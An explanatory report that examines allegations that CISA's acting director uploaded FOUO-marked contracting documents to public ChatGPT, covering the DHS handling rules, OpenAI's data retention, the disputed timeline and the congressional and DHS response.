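The department's rules for FOUO material date back to DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), a directive that covered employees and contractors. It defined FOUO as sensitive unclassified information whose unauthorized disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, the running of federal programs, or other work "essential to the national interest". The term was for information that no statute or regulation had already put in a specific category.

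The directive listed eleven types of FOUO information. Several could apply to a CISA contracting document, including information that someone could sell for profit, the names and versions of software on DHS systems, and data showing how well a system is protected. Any employee or contractor could mark information of a listed type as FOUO, and managers could mark other information too.

That made the marking easy to apply. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005) that the definition was a "catch-all" and that a marking could last indefinitely without review or appeal. The marking alone is therefore poor evidence that Gottumukkala's files were dangerous to disclose. DHS could even release an FOUO document to someone who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but only after an official had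 reviewed it.

Staff could share FOUO information only with people who had a "need-to-know", meaning they needed it to perform or assist in an authorized government function. The person holding the document decided whether someone met this standard, and was supposed to ask a supervisor or the document's originator when in doubt. The recipient did not need a security clearance.

The directive also barred staff from sending the information to personal email accounts or posting it on a public website, and it required any computer system that stored the information to have formal security approval under federal and DHS standards. Staff could send it by ordinary fax, by FedEx, or by regular email when encryption was impractical.

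DHS's combination of a need-to-know requirement and loose delivery methods makes some sense, though POGO thought it contradictory. DHS would tolerate a fairly insecure route to an authorized recipient, but sending documents to an unauthorized one broke the rules however secure the route was. An encrypted connection between Gottumukkala's computer and OpenAI would therefore not have made the upload acceptable.

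Anyone who learned of an unauthorized disclosure or suspected a compromise had to tell the originator and the local security official by the next working day. Reports of incidents on DHS computer systems also went to the agency's incident response center. The originator could then ask for an inquiry similar to the one DHS reportedly began in August 2025.

Managers had to take corrective action over violations, which could include discipline, and the head of each DHS agency had to ensure that the agency complied with the standards. Gottumukkala was the acting head of CISA in the summer of 2025.

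### Which rules applied in 2025?

DHS replaced the 2004 directive with a revised version, 11042.1, in January 2005, according to FAS's *Department of Homeland Security Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*. POGO's criticisms of the revision show that it kept the broad definition, the need-to-know test and the allowance for fax and regular email. DHS employees no longer had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but contractors and consultants still did. The *Private Sector SBU fact sheet* (2009), a guide for companies that run critical infrastructure, followed the revised directive and repeated the bans on personal email and internet posting.

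The revised directive was apparently still in use when Gottumukkala arrived at CISA. DHS last published its web page for *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015) in August 2015, and there is no sign that the department had canceled the directive ten years later. In a June 2025 notice to the Coast Guard, Murray treated FOUO as a current category when explaining which material could go into which chatbot.

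By then a government-wide system covered much of the same material. A 2010 executive order created the category of controlled unclassified information (CUI) to replace agencies' own differing markings. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, runs the system. As ISOO's *Transitioning to CUI* explains, an FOUO marking reflects an agency's own policy or practice, while CUI markings are only for types of information on an official registry. Those types are listed because a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect them.

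A document's contents decide whether it is CUI. A contracting document that revealed how an agency was comparing rival bids would probably be CUI even with an outdated label, because the registry has a category for that. Gottumukkala could still argue that the words on his files had no legal force, because old markings such as FOUO are "void" under the CUI regulation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), *32 CFR § 2002.20*. If a document fitted no category on the registry, the CUI rules would not cover it, but DHS's own directive still would.

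DHS had not finished moving to the new CUI system by the end of September 2024. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), DHS reported that it had completed its CUI policy and physical safeguards, but it gave the completion date for its information systems as "TBD", nearly three years after the deadline. Only 41 percent of agencies had finished their information systems by then.

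The Coast Guard did not start marking new documents as CUI until July 2026, according to *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information* (Barido, 2026). The Coast Guard told members to protect CUI exactly as they had protected FOUO material. An FOUO marking on a CISA document in the summer of 2025 would therefore have been unremarkable, and an employee following either set of rules would have handled the document in much the same way.

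The clearest federal rule on CUI and chatbots came too late to apply to Gottumukkala. On March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. ISOO's list of notices includes none specifically about AI before that date. However, the prohibition rests on the CUI regulation's safeguarding and sharing provisions, which were already in force in 2025. The notice is therefore good evidence of how ISOO, the office in charge of CUI, reads those provisions.

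### The same contract in DHSChat and in ChatGPT

Suppose a CISA official has a draft contract for network monitoring software, marked FOUO, and wants a chatbot to shorten it.

The question is easiest to answer for DHSChat. The U.S. Coast Guard's guide allows FOUO documents in it. CISA may have had different terms, but Murray explained the clearance by saying that DHS created the tool for its own employees, which would include CISA's. The official would still have to check the rules of behavior for any excluded data, and consider whether colleagues need to know the information before sharing the chat with them.

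If she uploads the contract to public ChatGPT, OpenAI receives a copy. The table compares the two uploads under the FOUO directive.

| Rule | DHSChat | Public ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients must have a need-to-know | She complies if every colleague with access needs the contract for work | She probably breaks it, because OpenAI has no government job to do with the contract |
| No personal email accounts | Does not apply | Does not literally apply, but the contract ends up in an outside account in a similar way |
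| No posting on public websites | Does not apply | She does not break it with a private chat, since strangers cannot open the file |
| Systems that store FOUO need security approval | The Coast Guard's guide indicates that DHSChat has it | No known approval for FOUO |

She could object that OpenAI does have a need-to-know, because its software cannot help with government work unless it receives the contract. But by that reasoning, staff could give FOUO documents to any online service they found useful. DHS banned personal email even though personal email providers also help people with their work.

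The approval rule is harder to reconcile with the uploads. DHS's earlier approval of ChatGPT did not cover FOUO documents, and McCord had since withdrawn it. An exception to the block may have restored Gottumukkala's access to the website, but that is very different from approving OpenAI's systems to store FOUO documents.

### What OpenAI could do with an upload

In mid-2025, OpenAI kept chats in a consumer account until the user deleted them, and then normally erased them within 30 days. It could keep them longer for legal or security reasons.

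OpenAI could also train its models on consumer chats unless users turned this off in their settings. Users could choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI did not use for training and normally deleted after 30 days. OpenAI did not train on data from its business products unless the customer agreed. OpenAI still received the document under all of these options.

Deleting a chat was also less effective than usual that summer. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve chatbot output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep saving new data under it until September 26. If Gottumukkala had uploaded a contract in July and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI would probably have had to keep at least ChatGPT's replies, which might have repeated parts of the contract.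 OpenAI said it stored this data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it.

Nobody has reported what settings Gottumukkala used or whether he deleted anything. Turning training off would have reduced the risk, but it would not have made the upload comply with the rules. ISOO's 2026 notice describes AI systems that draw on outside information but do not reuse what the user enters, which roughly fits public ChatGPT with training off. The notice's ban would still apply because the document leaves the agency's control.

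DHS would also have had little legal power over OpenAI. The *Private Sector SBU fact sheet* stated that companies had "no explicit legal liability" for disclosing FOUO information, although government contractors could face penalties under their contracts. DHS can require contractors that receive CUI from it to meet security requirements and report incidents, which was the purpose of a DHS rule in the Federal Register (2023). A consumer account comes with OpenAI's standard terms instead, so DHS could ask the company to remove a file but had no contract for that account requiring OpenAI to handle the file as the department wanted.

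### Could other users have seen the contents?

There is no public evidence that anything from Gottumukkala's files appeared in another person's ChatGPT answer. TechRepublic reported concerns within government about how quickly sensitive material could spread, given that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. The number of users is a poor guide to that risk, because users cannot browse one another's uploads.

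For a passage from a contract to reach a stranger through the model, several things would have to happen:

1. Gottumukkala's account would have to allow training.
2. OpenAI would have to include the chat in its training data.
3. A model would have to memorize the passage, instead of just learning general patterns from it.
4. Someone would have to enter a prompt that drew the passage out.

ChatGPT could in principle reproduce text from the uploaded files if they were used in training. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got it to reproduce passages from its training data. But models memorize text most readily when it appears many times in that data, so ChatGPT is unlikely to reproduce a contract that one person uploaded once. Such a leak would be hard to notice because very few people outside DHS know what the files contained, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

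The case against the uploads does not depend on any of this, because under the FOUO directive, giving a document to a recipient with no need-to-know is an unauthorized disclosure. The copy OpenAI received is therefore the more certain problem.

### Could unpublished terms have allowed the uploads?

Gottumukkala's best defense is that his exception came with written terms that allowed FOUO uploads, and that DHS has never released them. McCarthy's mention of "DHS controls" is consistent with this. DHS might, for example, have let him upload routine contracting papers but barred anything about network security. The automated alerts would not disprove this defense, since authorized use can trigger them too.

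As head of CISA, Gottumukkala could plausibly have lifted the FOUO designation from a CISA contract himself, because the 2004 directive allowed a manager responsible for a piece of information to decide that it was no longer FOUO. But the officials described the files as marked FOUO, and nobody has suggested that he or anyone else lifted the designation before the uploads.

It would also be odd for DHS to allow FOUO documents in ChatGPT just after blocking it for most of its staff, when even the department's looser 2023 policy had not allowed them. GSA's exceptions did not let users expose internal data either.

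If any of the files contained CUI, permission from CISA or DHS to bypass the ChatGPT block would not have been enough. The CUI regulation applies across the executive branch and has its own waiver provisions. No published account mentions such a waiver.

CISA's silence about whether the terms covered the files also counts slightly against him. If they did, CISA could have said so in January 2026 and answered the most damaging part of the story. But it may have had other reasons to say nothing, such as not wanting to confirm anonymous officials' accounts of an internal review.

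Any written terms would probably show whether the permission covered the uploads. Grassley asked Gottumukkala for any guidance he had received on the scope of his use, and for records of the intended and actual scope. Terms that allowed FOUO uploads would largely clear him of exceeding his permission. They would also mean that someone at CISA or DHS had agreed to let him send OpenAI the kind of material the block was probably meant to protect.

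## What did CISA say in January 2026, and do the dates fit?

CISA confirmed in January 2026 that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, and said he last used it in mid-July 2025. Anonymous officials told Politico that his uploads set off security alerts in August. Both accounts can be true if the alerts came a few weeks after the uploads, which is the most likely explanation, though not by a wide margin.

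CISA's account comes from McCarthy, who emailed a statement to Politico for its Tuesday, January 27, story. MeriTalk received a statement with much the same wording, and Bloomberg Law reported on one that CISA made on Wednesday. The excerpts the outlets quoted from McCarthy are consistent with one another.

### The statement, clause by clause

McCarthy said Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place". This confirms the officials' claim that he had special access, but it leaves out who approved it and what the controls were.

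She also did not specify which version of ChatGPT he used. The officials said it was the public one, and Grassley later attributed that detail to CISA, although it does not appear in the quotes that outlets published. The officials are probably right, because if CISA had bought a version with better protections, McCarthy could have answered much of the criticism by saying so.

She called the use "short-term and limited" without giving a start date or any figures. If CISA approved the request within days of Gottumukkala's arrival on May 19, he could have used ChatGPT for about eight weeks. "Limited" might refer to how often he used it, for what tasks, or what he entered. Uploading four contracting documents could count as limited use even if none of them should have been uploaded.

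The only date she gave was for his last use of ChatGPT, "in mid-July 2025". Taken literally, this means he had not used it since then, even on a personal phone. CISA could not easily have checked that, because its records would normally cover only its own computers and networks.

She said he had used the chatbot under an "authorized temporary exception granted to some employees". This wording implies that other employees also had exceptions, but it does not give the date his ended.

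Finally, CISA said its "security posture remains to block access to ChatGPT by default". The word "remains" suggests that CISA had not relaxed the rule since the summer, but it does not show whether anyone at CISA still had an exception in January 2026. In February, Grassley asked Gottumukkala whether he was still using public ChatGPT for government business or planned to.

Bloomberg Law's summary adds that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT "for work". The phrase may be the reporter's paraphrase, since the other outlets do not quote McCarthy on why Gottumukkala used it.

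### "Short-term" and "temporary"

McCarthy called the use "short-term" and the exception "temporary". MeriTalk's headline combined these into "short term exception", a phrase she does not use in the quoted text.

The difference matters because Gottumukkala could have kept his access after he stopped using ChatGPT. If CISA had given him a six-month exception, for example, and he had stopped after eight weeks, he could still have opened the site in August. But if the exception itself ended in mid-July, the block should have stopped him from opening ChatGPT on his work computer after that.

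Grassley changed the meaning further when he wrote that the access "was supposed to be" short-term and limited. McCarthy had described what happened, whereas his wording implies that someone set those limits beforehand. There may have been such a condition, but she did not mention one.

Pandagle reported that the authorization "was for mid-July 2025", but McCarthy had given mid-July as the time of Gottumukkala's last use. Someone who read only that report might conclude that Gottumukkala got access in July and was still using ChatGPT in August, although McCarthy meant that he had stopped by then.

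### What about the uploads?

The quoted text neither confirms nor denies the uploads, and it does not mention the security alerts or the review. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* said she appeared to dismiss the incident. She played it down but disputed only its timing.

McCarthy had been much more combative about another story that month. After press reports about Gottumukkala's attempt to remove Costello on January 15, she discouraged reporting based on "inaccurate or incomplete information" from "disgruntled individuals at CISA", according to IBTimes UK. The quoted parts of the ChatGPT statement contain no similar attack on anonymous sources. This is modest evidence that CISA could not truthfully deny the uploads, but it may also have had a policy of not discussing internal reviews.

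CISA and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a follow-up from The Independent. Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica also followed up, asking whether the review had ended, but got no confirmation.

In March 2026 a DHS spokesperson said that "the investigation has concluded". Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) makes clear that this referred to the investigation into staff who had scheduled or approved Gottumukkala's polygraph. That investigation has no known connection to the review of the ChatGPT uploads, so the comment does not answer Belanger's question.

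### Does Trump's AI order matter here?

McCarthy also said CISA was "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" and to delivering on President Trump's executive order on AI. She did not claim that the order authorized Gottumukkala's access, but mentioning it made his use of ChatGPT sound like part of the president's policy. Hansen described the order as meant to encourage AI use across federal agencies, which goes beyond its text.

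Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, and the Federal Register (2025) published it as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and assigned three main tasks:

- White House advisers, working with other officials, had 180 days to write an action plan for AI.
- The advisers had to review what agencies had done under President Biden's revoked AI order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that got in the way of the new policy, where the law allowed.
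- OMB had 60 days to revise two of its memos to fit the new policy.

None of these concerns employees' use of chatbots.

The one passage in Trump's order that looks like a possible basis for an exception did not cover McCord's memo restricting chatbots. It told agencies to take steps to provide "all available exemptions" from obstructive rules they could not change immediately, but it applied only to actions they had taken under Biden's order. McCord issued his memo four months after Trump's order. The 2023 policy that had allowed ChatGPT at DHS was not covered either, because it was six days older than Biden's order.

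The order affected agencies more directly through OMB's memos, which the White House (2025) released in revised form that April. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks". Someone at CISA could reasonably have cited this as a reason to let its acting director try ChatGPT.

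Vought's memo would have been a poor reason to let Gottumukkala upload sensitive documents. Vought wrote that it did not supersede more general federal policies, so the existing rules on sensitive information still applied. He also wanted agencies to set clear expectations for how their staff used AI. He wanted contracts for AI products to stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without the agency's express permission, a protection that a consumer account lacks.

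Gottumukkala could also have followed the president's policy just as well with DHSChat, if he had access to it by then.

### How far apart are the dates?

If "mid-July" means about July 15, the first week of August fell 17 to 23 days after Gottumukkala's last use. Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* described McCarthy as "slightly disputing" the officials' account. IBTimes UK wrote that her statement was "disproving" their timeline, but the statement could not disprove it because she published no record to support the date she gave.

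McCarthy's date contradicts the officials' account only if the alerts came soon after the uploads. In the published retellings, the officials dated the alerts to August but said only that the uploads happened in the summer. Mediaite made the conflict look larger by saying Politico had reported that the "breaches occurred in August".

Outlets also differ on when the alerts began. Hansen wrote that the warnings were "as recent as" the first week of August, which could mean some came in July, when, by CISA's account, Gottumukkala was still using ChatGPT. But The American Bazaar attributed the August date to all four officials and reported multiple warnings in the first week "alone", which suggests more came later in the month. Hansen was probably summarizing loosely.

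The timing matters because Gottumukkala may no longer have had permission to use ChatGPT by August, and because a wrong date would make the rest of CISA's statement less credible. It doesn't affect the FOUO rules, which would have applied equally in July and August.

### Why might they differ?

The alerts may have come late. An agency can scan files as they leave its network, or keep records of the traffic and search them later. A search in August could turn up a July upload, perhaps after security staff added a rule for FOUO markings or checked what people with exceptions had been doing. A single search could also flag several weeks of uploads at once, which would explain why several warnings came in one week. Pandagle's thinly sourced mention of an internal audit fits this explanation.

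There are two problems with this. Automated leak warnings should normally come within minutes of an upload, and a later search would need a stored copy of the files, or at least a record of their names or markings.

Gottumukkala may instead have used ChatGPT after mid-July, with the sensors catching it promptly. McCarthy's date would then be wrong. "Mid-July" is oddly vague, since CISA could presumably look up the exact day in its logs. She may have relied on Gottumukkala's memory, or assumed that he stopped when his exception ended.

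If Gottumukkala's exception was still open in August, he at least had permission to visit the site. If it had ended, he was using ChatGPT without permission, and CISA would need to explain why the block had not stopped him. One official said that he "abused" his access, which could just as easily refer to the uploads as to use after the exception ended.

An honest mistake about the date is easier to believe than a deliberate falsehood, which would have been risky for CISA. DHS had already reviewed what Gottumukkala uploaded, and at least four officials who knew about the incident were talking to the press.

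The officials could also be mistaken. They spoke to Politico more than five months after the alerts, and may have confused the month of the alerts with the month of the meetings about them, which reportedly also took place in August. All four gave the same month, which supports their account, but less strongly if they all learned the date from the same internal review, since one error in the review would have misled them all.

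A delay in the alerts is somewhat more likely than the alternatives, mainly because neither side would have to be wrong about a date it was well placed to know. Evidence that CISA's sensors reported uploads immediately would make late use the better explanation.

### Which records would settle it?

| Record | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| The security alerts, with the time of each upload and the time of each warning | Whether the warnings came late |
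| CISA's web logs for Gottumukkala's account | When he last opened ChatGPT on a work computer |
| The approval of his exception, and the history of changes to the web filter | Whether he could still reach the site in August |
| The history of his ChatGPT account at OpenAI | When he uploaded each file, including from a personal device |

The alerts would be the most useful evidence for checking the dates. If they showed an upload on July 14 and a warning on August 4, both accounts could be true. If the upload and warning were both in August, McCarthy was wrong about when Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT. If both were in July, the officials had the wrong month.

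OpenAI's records would be a good check because neither CISA nor the anonymous officials produced them. They might be incomplete if Gottumukkala deleted his chats, though a court order in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep some deleted material that summer.

Grassley's February requests would cover much of this, since he defined "records" to include electronic data. He did not specifically request the alerts, but the review's findings would probably include their dates.

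## What did Congress and DHS do afterwards?

Members of Congress criticized Gottumukkala and asked him for records, and DHS moved him out of CISA in February 2026. It is unclear whether Congress got the records. The ChatGPT story probably added to the pressure to move him but was probably not the main reason, because DHS had reportedly known about the uploads for six months by then and he had other troubles.

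### Thompson's criticism

Soon after the story appeared, Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said of Gottumukkala, "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead," according to MeriTalk. He also accused Noem and her "minions" of wrecking the department's credibility.

Thompson had doubted Gottumukkala since at least December, when Politico reported the failed polygraph. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), all senior House Democrats, wrote to Noem that the result raised serious questions about his fitness to lead CISA. They also objected to his "persistence in seeking access to highly sensitive information" that he did not need. They demanded a briefing by January 9 and wanted DHS to clear the personnel records of the six career employees it had suspended over the test.

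Both complaints concern access to information without a need-to-know. Gottumukkala allegedly sought such access for himself in the polygraph case and gave it to a company in the ChatGPT case.

Thompson's January statement was a reaction to press reports, so it is not separate evidence about the uploads. As a minority-party member, he could not call a committee hearing or issue a subpoena on his own. Grassley, a Republican who chaired a Senate committee, was in a stronger position.

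### Grassley's eight questions

Senator Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala about his use of ChatGPT on February 5, 2026, nine days after Politico's story, and asked for answers by February 19 (Grassley, 2026). He had already written to CISA about the security of its data in July 2024 and March 2025, after a cyberattack exposed information on US infrastructure.

| Subject | What Grassley requested | What an answer could reveal |
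| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A response to each allegation in Politico's report | Whether Gottumukkala uploaded the files at all |
| Reason and approval | Why he wanted public ChatGPT, and all records on the basis for the approval | Who agreed to it, and whether anyone objected |
| Scope | The intended scope of his use and the actual scope | Whether he went beyond what he had permission to do |
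| Guidance | Any guidance, policy or scoping documents he received | Whether anyone told him to keep FOUO material out |
| Files | A list and a copy of everything he uploaded | How sensitive the documents were |
| Review | The unredacted review and its findings | Whether DHS found any harm or a breach of policy |
| OpenAI | Whether anyone had tried to get the files removed and, if not, why not | Whether DHS tried to limit the exposure |
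| Continued use | Whether he still used public ChatGPT for official business, or planned to | Whether the "temporary" access had really ended |

The files would probably be the most valuable of these, because Grassley's staff could read them and judge the possible harm themselves, instead of having to choose between the accounts of anonymous officials and CISA's press office.

IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala After Uploading Sensitive* (2026) reported that Gottumukkala and senior DHS officials discussed whether any remedial action was necessary. An obvious step would have been to ask OpenAI to delete the files, although the court order in the New York Times case might have limited what the company could delete.

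Grassley did not ask how many other employees had exceptions or when they got them, which would help show whether Gottumukkala received special treatment. He also addressed the letter only to Gottumukkala, although DHS headquarters had reportedly taken part in the review. He was therefore asking Gottumukkala to hand over an investigation of himself that he may not have had in full.

### Did Gottumukkala reply?

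It is unclear whether Gottumukkala or anyone else at CISA answered the letter. A letter from a committee chairman is only a request unless the committee follows it with a subpoena. The deadline fell just after DHS funding was due to run out and one week before the department moved Gottumukkala.

On June 11, Grassley wrote to Nick Andersen, who had replaced Gottumukkala as acting director, mainly to ask about a separate leak (Grassley, 2026). An employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor, had reportedly stored passwords and cloud keys for the agency's systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software code. Grassley cited his February letter about ChatGPT as an earlier example of his concern, but did not mention an answer to it.

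This is weak evidence that he never got a reply, because he also listed his 2024 and 2025 letters to CISA without saying whether the agency had replied.

Grassley's wording in June is slightly more informative, because he still referred to "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information. Grassley might have put it more firmly if Gottumukkala had admitted to the uploads in a reply. But he may have been careful about something CISA had told him in private.

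### Two hearings, neither about ChatGPT

Gottumukkala testified to House committees twice in early 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee questioned him on January 21, six days before Politico published its story. Lawmakers pressed him about cuts to CISA's workforce, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026).

At the second hearing, on February 11, members of the House Appropriations subcommittee that handles DHS's budget could have asked Gottumukkala about ChatGPT and the polygraph. He appeared before them less than a week after Grassley's letter, but nobody mentioned either subject, according to the transcript, CQ's *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026).

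Members asked him about three other subjects:

- **A reorganization plan.** Mark Amodei, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that CISA had not sent one and gave the agency until Friday evening to produce it or explain why it didn't exist. Gottumukkala later said that CISA had not begun any structural reorganization that would affect its core functions.
- **Staff transfers.** Gottumukkala said that CISA had sent about 70 people to other parts of DHS over the past year, including a handful to ICE, and had received more than 30 in return.
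- **The shutdown.** He expected about 900 employees to work without pay if funding lapsed. CISA would also have to stop proactively scanning for security weaknesses.

Gottumukkala (2026) kept to the effects of a shutdown in his written testimony too.

The members probably stayed silent on ChatGPT more because of the occasion than because CISA's explanation satisfied them. Amodei had called the hearing to discuss a shutdown that could begin that weekend, and the witnesses came from five agencies. Several Democrats used their time to criticize immigration enforcement after the deaths of two American citizens in Minnesota. Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat, asked the witnesses nothing, and Thompson was not on the subcommittee. Amodei said members could also submit questions in writing, so someone could have raised ChatGPT that way.

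### The move to DHS headquarters

DHS reassigned Gottumukkala on February 26 to be director of strategic implementation at its headquarters. Andersen, who had been running CISA's cybersecurity division, took over at the agency. Andersen had earlier been the CIO of the Coast Guard and the chief information security officer of Vermont.

An unnamed DHS official told reporters that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The official credited him with taking on a "bloated bureaucracy" and "wrangling contracts" to save taxpayers money. If he was cutting contracts himself, that could explain why he had contracting documents he wanted ChatGPT's help with, but DHS has not drawn that connection.

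The next day, a senior official told Axios the move was part of Noem's efforts "to stop waste, fraud and abuse". In Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026), a senior official said Gottumukkala would keep working to save taxpayers money.

This explanation is not very convincing. DHS itself said Gottumukkala had already been cutting costs at CISA, and it did not explain why he had to leave to continue. He also went from running an agency of more than 2,300 people to a job with no clear duties. India West (2026) noted that DHS's website did not list the position.

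He reportedly held the new job only until March. Trump announced on March 5 that he was removing Noem, effective March 31, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Replaces Noem as Homeland Chief After Rocky Tenure* (2026). Gottumukkala owed his posts in South Dakota and at CISA to Noem, so he may have left because she did. There is no public explanation for his departure, and it is unclear whether he was forced out.

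### Did the ChatGPT episode cause the move?

Outlets reporting the reassignment mentioned the ChatGPT uploads along with two other controversies, the polygraph and Gottumukkala's attempts to remove Costello. None reported that Noem or anyone else at DHS had moved him because of the uploads.

The timing somewhat supports the idea that Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT was a factor in his move. DHS moved him 30 days after the story appeared and three weeks after a Republican committee chairman demanded the files. The uploads were also embarrassing for a cybersecurity agency, in a way that was easy to understand.

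But the anonymous officials said DHS was already reviewing the uploads in August 2025. If so, the department left Gottumukkala in charge for six months after learning of them. CISA also defended his use of ChatGPT in January. If the uploads contributed to his removal, it was probably because they had become public, not because DHS had just discovered how serious they were.

The polygraph story was at least as damaging as the ChatGPT story, and it came out first. Gottumukkala reportedly failed the test in July 2025 while seeking access to sensitive intelligence about cyber threats. He denied failing, and DHS called the test "unsanctioned" and "misleading". Career employees were also suspended in connection with the test, which gave staff and Democrats in Congress a second grievance.

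The dispute with Costello is the closest in time. Other political appointees had blocked Gottumukkala's attempt to remove him in January. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gottumukkala finally succeeded on February 26, only hours before DHS removed Gottumukkala himself. Accounts differ on what happened to Costello:

- MeriTalk, citing Cybersecurity Dive, reported that DHS was reassigning him to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.
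- SecurityWeek (2026), citing Politico, reported that he and Kevin Diana, CISA's acting head of personnel, could choose between another job in DHS and resigning.
- FedScoop later reported that he had resigned.

These fit together if DHS offered him the transfer and he turned it down.

The two removals may have been connected. Costello's removal may have finally led officials who had protected him a month earlier to push for Gottumukkala's. Or DHS may have decided to replace several of CISA's leaders at once, in which case the timing would be little evidence that any one controversy was the cause. FedScoop reported that DHS was also replacing technology officials at headquarters, which makes a broader shake-up plausible.

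CISA was also in poor shape by February, with many of its staff gone, and Axios noted that Republican officials were among those worried about its condition. Employees who told Cybersecurity Dive that they welcomed the change talked about stability, budgets and Andersen's competence, and none of those quoted mentioned ChatGPT. One US official said that Gottumukkala "didn't bring confidence to CISA at a time when CISA needed it".

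India West, citing Politico, reported that Noem had hesitated to remove him because another failed appointment would reflect badly on her. If that is true, DHS's praise was probably meant to protect her, and his removal had been under consideration for some time. The ChatGPT exception would then have been one of several reasons to go ahead with it. Messages among Noem's staff from January and February could show how much it mattered.

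After the reassignment, Thompson said he had made his concerns about Gottumukkala's leadership clear "time and again" and that he looked forward to working with Andersen. He did not single out ChatGPT either.

### Later disclosures

The findings of DHS's review, the uploaded files and the terms of the exception do not appear to have become public by December 2026. DHS or CISA may have given some of this to Grassley privately.

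Noem's departure improved the chances of an outside investigation. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, encouraged employees to cooperate with the department's inspector general, who had opened several inquiries into DHS's conduct under Noem, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem's Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping DHS Purge*. There is no sign that any of these inquiries covers the ChatGPT uploads. The inspector general would be well placed to examine the uploads because the office can obtain internal records without relying on CISA's leaders.

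Some of the people who could explain the exception have left or were being replaced. Costello, whose office reportedly granted it, no longer works at CISA. In early March, FedScoop reported that DHS was replacing its chief information security officer, Hemant Baidwan, and his deputy, Amanda Day.

McCord was DHS's acting CISO by August 2026, but Baidwan may have held the post in the summer of 2025. If he did, and if DHS still followed the old waiver rules, Gottumukkala's request for an exception should have gone to Baidwan for a decision, and McCord may have had no formal part in it.
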